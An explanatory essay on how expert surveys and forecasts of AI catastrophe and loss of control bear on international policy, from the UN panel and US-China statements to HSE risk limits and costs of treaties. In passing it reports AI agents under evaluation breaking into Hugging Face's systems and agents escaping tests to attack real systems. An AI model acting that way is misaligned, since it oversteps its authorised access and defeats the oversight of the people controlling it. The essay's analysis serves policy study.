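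The report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition found broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause this. Experts disagreed about the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur". A third group thought it had a modest likelihood but could be severe enough to deserve attention.

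An average of those views would describe none of the three groups well. It would also hide what they disagree about. The 2025 edition separates two questions, whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. In simplified form,

*P*(loss of control) = *P*(able) × *P*(uses the ability, if able)

Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that AI will become able to cause a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that its goals would then lead it to cause one. Another expert gives 80% and 50%. Their overall estimates are 0.1% and 40%. A minister who saw only the average, about 20%, could not tell whether to pay for research into AI's future abilities or into its goals. These figures are invented, but the forecasters in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration disagreed about both kinds of question.

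Describing the disagreement in words also has a drawback. "Some" could mean three experts or forty, so readers can't tell whether those who expect a loss of control are a fringe or a large minority. ESPAI is more informative because it reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment from loss of control. The report could have published each author's probability without choosing one as the official answer.

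The 2026 edition again left the disagreement open, but noted that AI systems had improved at some of the relevant skills, such as working autonomously. Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late.

In a 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. His reports leave out such figures, which makes sense if their purpose is to show where a hundred experts agree and disagree.

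### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which has 40 members from all regions. Its yearly report is meant to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's mandate neither requires nor forbids an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

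The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His statement puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI is safe, but it would be true whether the risk were 0.1% or 90%.

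The same report does estimate how fast AI's abilities are growing, which researchers can measure. The complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 a year. The range is wide even though the estimate comes from tests that researchers can repeat. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would also require predicting what people and AI systems will do with those abilities.

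In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed up with a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The panel explains that three conditions researchers had long warned about were all present: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it adds that uncertainty about one is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

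The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. The panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so an episode that ends after a week could count. The report's definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. A reader who combines the two definitions could easily conclude that the catastrophe experts disagree about has already begun. The same person leads both bodies, so their refusal to give a single figure is weaker evidence than two separate decisions would be.

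### What the Secretary-General has asked for

In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published the experts' extinction warning, UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to citing it when he told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. This misstated the warning, as ControlAI's German campaign later did. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Guterres supported a new UN body and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency and the IPCC as possible models.

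The UN Secretary-General has continued to rely on warnings more than on estimates. When he opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, he described AI as advancing "at runaway speed" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). His four priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

On 23 November 2026, he and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to the UN's report, carried by allAfrica, he pointed to alarm among leading AI developers, recent outages and cyberattacks, and AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not always anticipated. He said governments had a responsibility to take the developers' warnings seriously. He did not give a probability or mention a survey.

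Accounts of Guterres's main request differ. In the UN's account, he called on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes a more demanding request, because a country can finish negotiating a framework long before it has safeguards in place. Guterres may well have asked for talks to begin now and end within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that states should be "working toward" such a framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

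Guterres's request does not oblige any state to act, because a Secretary-General has no power to compel states. He leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to pursue the deadline. The framework he described would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also help every country put these into practice.

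That last element matters more to many governments than extinction does. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Those concerns could as easily have been about job losses, deepfakes or falling behind as about a catastrophe.

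### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

An agreement without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies building the strongest models, so contacts between the two countries matter more than their limited results suggest. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither measure limits what either country may build.

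Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

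| | Written or officially announced | Reported remark only |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Bilateral dialogue, channel for AI incidents | |
| November 2026 | China's account: keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions |

China's sentence is an official description of what the countries should do, not a text that both signed. A slightly firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

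None of these contacts produced a published estimate of catastrophic risk. An agreement on human control doesn't need one, because Trump could call extinction fears a hoax and still want a person to approve every missile launch.

### Doubt or diplomacy?

Diplomats may have left out probabilities because they distrusted them or because they could not agree on one. If disagreement were the only reason, scientists who were free to write what they wanted should have been willing to give a figure. The International AI Safety Report was written by scientists with that freedom, and it still describes a range of opinions instead. Doubt about the numbers therefore explains at least part of the omission.

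Climate reports show that governments can agree on a text that includes probabilities. They approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and those summaries contain many probabilities. The IPCC's written guidance defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, and it also covers how to rate the strength of the evidence. In 2021, the IPCC estimated that humans had likely warmed the planet by between 0.8 and 1.3°C since the late nineteenth century. Such ranges rely partly on expert judgment, but also on more than a century of temperature readings and on models that scientists can test against those readings. The studies of AI catastrophe have no comparable measurements and don't share a definition of the outcome. If an AI panel used the word "likely" without the methods behind it, its guesses would look better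 supported than they are.

However, doubt about the estimates can't explain everything the declarations leave out. Governments could have reported ESPAI's median of 5% without endorsing it, or written that experts disagree sharply, as the scientists did. The Bletchley text mentions uncertainty about how fast AI is changing, but not any dispute about whether it could end humanity.

Negotiation better explains these omissions. If a government signed a text that put the chance of disaster at 5%, voters might ask why it had promised only to keep meeting. Vague wording also lets governments with very different views sign the same text. The undefined "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration and the repeated "as appropriate" in the Paris Call seem to come from this kind of bargaining.

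Diplomatic texts rarely contain probabilities. The preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon all mankind, without estimating the probability of one. Its negotiators didn't need to agree on the odds to agree that the danger was worth reducing. The lack of a figure in the AI declarations is therefore weaker evidence of doubt, or of bargaining, than it first appears. The drafts would be better evidence, because they would show whether anyone proposed a number and who removed it.

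## Do the estimates justify international action?

To argue from an estimate of AI risk to an international agreement, a campaigner needs four premises:

1. The risk is not negligible.
2. It depends partly on what developers in other countries do.
3. Coordination between countries would lower it.
4. The reduction is worth the cost.

Whether a treaty is justified depends on how well it would work and what burdens it would impose, as well as on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% has no reason to back a treaty if she expects every government to break it. An effective treaty that imposes little burden might win support even from someone who puts the chance at 0.1%.

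Most surveys provide evidence only about the size of the risk, and their best-known figures are global, not broken down by country. The case that foreign developers matter rests on a separate argument that an engineered virus, or an AI system outside anyone's control, would spread across borders. Acting on its own, Norway could close every AI company on its territory and barely change the danger to Norwegians. The United States could do far more because so many of the leading developers are American. For the United States, the case for a treaty depends on whether developers in China or elsewhere would continue the work that American companies gave up.

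### Risk with and without an agreement

No published survey seems to have collected estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe both with and without an international agreement. The closest is a study of biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

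The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models private and protected them against users who try to bypass the safeguards, and major economies made gene-synthesis companies screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

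This is some evidence that a policy shared by major economies can lower one kind of AI risk. But the experts assumed that the safeguards were in place. They did not estimate whether governments would agree to them, or whether a terrorist could order from a company in a country that had not agreed to them.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, addressed the policy question more directly at a 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute. The organisers wanted to find which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. To judge policies on computing hardware, they looked at how many developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The number of developers might affect how easily governments can coordinate, but it is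 not an estimate of risk.

The Delphi study compares risk with and without mitigation. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from about 17% to 9% when they assumed pragmatic measures. But each expert could have had in mind national laws, voluntary action by companies or a treaty. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. They argue that cyberattacks, disinformation and racing between developers cross borders and may need international coordination, but the experts' ratings do not test this argument.

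In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their estimates of extinction risk. A future survey could ask about a treaty in the same way, but the question would need careful wording because governments are most likely to sign a treaty after something frightening has happened. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

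| | AI proves frightening | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 10% | 0.5% |

The treaty halves the risk in both the dangerous future and the safer one. Yet the average risk is 7.6% with a treaty and 2.8% without one, because most treaties occur in the dangerous future. Anyone comparing only these averages would wrongly conclude that treaties increase the risk. Researchers should estimate how much a treaty would change the risk if everything before the treaty were the same.

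### Comparing the estimates with safety limits

One way to judge whether a risk is negligible is to compare it with risks that governments already regulate. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidelines for risks of death. If an activity imposes a risk on members of the public for society's benefit, HSE regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". In between, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

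In the XPT, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. At a constant yearly rate over the 78 years from 2022, these come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year.

| | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| AI experts' median for extinction | 1 in 2,600 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction | 1 in 20,000 |
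| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The experts' figure is nearly four times HSE's limit. The superforecasters' figure is half the limit, but about 50 times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Under these guidelines, even the lower estimate would justify requiring every reasonably practicable precaution, but the two groups would disagree about whether AI development could continue at all.

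The assumption of constant risk matters because the experts expected much less danger before 2030 (about 1 in 40,000 a year) than in the following two decades (about 1 in 1,800 a year). A regulator who looked only at the current year would find the risk tolerable until it had risen well past the limit, which is too late if an agreement takes years to negotiate.

HSE's limits for individuals may also be wrong for a danger that threatens everyone at once. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people separately faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, about 820,000 would die annually and humanity would survive. If everyone faced the same chance of dying together, the average number of deaths would be the same, but humanity would have about a 1% chance of dying out in each century. HSE itself gives extra weight to hazards that could affect future generations.

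HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It may be even less suited to AI.

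HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, extended the limit to larger accidents by assuming that an accident that kills ten times as many people should be ten times less likely. For an accident that killed everyone, this rule would allow a chance of about 1 in 820 billion a year. Asteroids and other natural hazards exceed that limit by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and nobody could show that any technology met it.

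The US Army Corps of Engineers looks closely at any levee whose failure would kill 1,000 or more people on average, even if the estimated chance of failure is below 1 in a million a year, because its methods for estimating such small probabilities are limited (USACE, 2019). The same doubt should apply to a very low estimate of extinction risk.

Saeri and colleagues cite American dam guidelines to support calling a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly a hundred times HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths. But the Bureau of Reclamation, which wrote one of those guidelines, uses the yearly chance that a dam fails and the number of deaths that would result, whereas the Delphi study's catastrophes include $100 billion in fraud losses with no deaths.

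Even if only a hundredth of the 10% involved mass deaths, the chance of an event with a million deaths would be about 1 in 5,000 a year, which equals HSE's limit for an event with 50 deaths. However, the format of the Delphi question may have inflated the answers. The result is a reason to examine these risks more closely, but the Delphi figures are too uncertain to show that AI has crossed a legal or engineering limit.

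### How much is prevention worth?

Safety limits do not weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. Expected-harm reasoning does, by multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. A measure is worthwhile on this reasoning if

*e* × *P* × *N* > *C*

where *P* is the probability of extinction without the measure, *e* is the fraction of that risk the measure removes, *N* is the number of people alive and *C* is the cost of the measure in lives.

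Suppose a ban on more advanced AI caused 10 million deaths by delaying medical research. To make up for them, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.12 percentage points (10 million divided by the world population of 8.2 billion). That is 4% of the risk if the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right, and about a third if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up AI altogether if no amount of safety work could bring the risk to zero. Whether the planner would give it up depends on how much people gain from extra wealth. If there is no limit to how much better off AI could make them, the expected gain from building it can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot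 for safety.

The model has a single planner, so it helps assess whether a reduction is worth the cost, but not whether rival governments could achieve one.

Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, almost any probability would justify almost any measure. The formula avoids that extreme by counting only people alive now, and a measure can fail its test. If the risk is 0.01%, the upper limit LeCun has given, the ban in the example would cause twelve times as many deaths as it could prevent.

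### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not put such figures into a formula. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) makes several objections, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

They first argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases to count. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end civilisation either, but they have counted thousands of small impacts, and can extrapolate to large ones and calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have no physical theory of that kind, so they have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates of practically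 zero.

Disagreement this wide is a good reason not to treat the XPT's 3% as a measurement. It is a weaker reason to ignore the forecasts, because it also shows that informed people have not been able to rule the danger out.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can identify the forecasters who are good at judging rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never answers below 1%. With ordinary questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this flaw under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions about rare events, and their answers to those differ only slightly.

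The number of questions needed is so large partly because of which questions are chosen. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. Researchers could run that test with bee stings or lightning deaths to see who estimates small probabilities well, although Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that skill at forecasting lightning deaths need not carry over to superintelligence.

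Narayanan and Kapoor next object that the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters infinitely if they answer zero and the event happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to answer high. These biases are plausible, but their size is unknown. In ESPAI, at least, enthusiasts do not seem to have inflated the median. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases could push estimates down, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That political principle does not make the low estimates more accurate.

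Their objection about legitimacy rests on the same principle. A government that limits what people may do should be able to explain why, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 3% is not an explanation. This matters most when the limits burden some people more than others, as they would if governments stopped companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

But a government can justify a rule without a precise probability. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low. According to the Health and Safety Executive, public consultation confirmed that people wanted the controls. AI companies also need to justify the risk they may be creating, since most of the people it would endanger have not agreed to it.

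### Acting without an exact figure

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is Grace's point, in AI Impacts' FAQ, that policy always rests on a guess about the future. Even doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or action would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that this confidence conflicts with their scepticism about everyone else's forecasts.

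This reply shows that governments have to guess, but not that a survey median is a good guess. An unreliable estimate may justify a cheap, reversible measure but not closing an industry.

Another reply is that precaution does not need an exact figure. HSE applies the precautionary principle when evidence or a plausible causal explanation gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. The science must also be too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment.

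AI seems to meet both conditions. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and their agents have already broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the forecasters using the example of an unsupported claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. That claim fails HSE's first condition because there is no evidence that aliens are on their way, so a regulator can ignore it whatever the stated probability.

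Precaution is a good reason to start acting, but it does not settle how much to do, such as whether to require incident reports or impose a ban. Under the United Nations' 1992 definition, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost effective measures", so someone still has to judge costs and effects. HSE addresses this by constructing scenarios that range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst one possible. For AI, the first might be a costly cyberattack and the second extinction, and they would lead to very different treaties.

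### Forecasts that already assume a response

Forecasters may give a low estimate because they expect governments to act, as many in LEAP did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a release because the company had already released them.

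Anyone who uses such a forecast to argue against regulation is reasoning in a circle. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% includes a 90% chance that governments respond well, which would leave a risk of 0.1%. If *x* is the risk when they don't respond, then

0.38% = (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × *x*)

and *x* is 2.9%. This imaginary superforecaster almost agrees with the AI experts about the danger of doing nothing.

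Policymakers need an estimate of the risk without new measures, but that is hard to define for AI. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, and in a climate estimate they can assume that nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, AI companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so a forecast "without safety work" would be unrealistic. A survey could avoid this problem by taking current rules and practices as its baseline and specifying one addition, such as mandatory testing in the United States and China.

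### The risks of an agreement

An agreement can create new dangers. HSE tells its staff to check whether a safety measure would do this, because a ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt to dangerous advances that would leave people free to use today's safe AI. The institute's president argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the researchers acknowledge that their proposal has serious drawbacks. People would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and an authoritarian government might take advantage of the agreement.

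The lost benefits are the easiest of these to include in a calculation, at least in principle, and concentrated power is harder. A treaty that allowed only a few licensed companies or governments to develop advanced AI might lower the risk of an accident but give those few more control over everyone else. Concentrated power was already among the Delphi experts' main worries, so a badly designed treaty could prevent one kind of catastrophe but cause another.

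A treaty could increase the risk it is meant to reduce if only one side complies. Suppose the chance of extinction is 3% without a treaty and 1.5% if both the United States and China comply with one. If one of them cheats, the chance rises to 4%, because the less careful side takes the lead. The treaty then lowers the overall risk only if the chance that both comply is above 40%. Inspections and incentives would both make compliance more likely. In one scenario from the Metaculus workshop, China at first resists a limit on large training runs, but accepts it in return for access to AI chips.

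### Which measures need a high estimate?

The four kinds of measure that campaigners and governments have proposed differ greatly in the harm they would do, so they need different levels of risk to justify them. The table applies the expected-harm formula to each one, using invented figures for the lives lost because useful technology arrives later.

| Measure | Assumed cost in lives | Share of the risk it must remove if the risk is 3% | If it is 0.38% | If it is 0.01% |
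|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents | 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| Testing before release | 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Limits on development | 1 million | 0.4% | 3% | Impossible |
| Ban on more advanced AI | 10 million | 4% | 32% | Impossible |

Incident sharing makes sense at any of these estimates, and probably would even if the risk of extinction were zero, because a report of a cyberattack in one country helps others stop the next one. It also requires little trust, since a government that shares its reports loses little if another doesn't.

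The case for testing also holds if the estimated risk is low. Testers can use the same test to look for signs of a loss of control and to find out whether a model helps criminals break into hospitals or make a virus. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are helpful even if the existential risk is negligible, and testing for misuse could meet that standard. The reader who questioned their confidence reasonably added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Incident reports alone would probably not meet that condition, because they arrive after something has gone wrong.

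Limits on development need stronger justification because they delay useful products as well as dangerous ones and may achieve little if other countries ignore them. They can be worthwhile even if the superforecasters' estimate is right, but only with reasonable evidence, which no survey has provided, that they work and that the main developers would comply.

The case for a ban depends more on the risk estimate than the case for other measures does. If a ban led to 100 million deaths instead of 10 million, it would have to remove about two-fifths of the risk to be worthwhile under the AI experts' 3% estimate, and no ban could be worthwhile under the superforecasters' 0.38%. People who give great weight to future generations would accept a ban at a much lower probability, while those who expect it to bring war or tyranny would require a higher one. Even a high estimate is not enough by itself,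 because a ban that one major developer ignores might remove none of the risk.

Governments could tie limits to AI's capabilities, as they discussed in Seoul, without first settling the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful for policy because forecasters can build a track record with them.

Such forecasts can also be badly wrong. Most participants in the biosecurity study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio discovered the mistake by running the test, and negotiators could use similar tests to decide when a limit should take effect.
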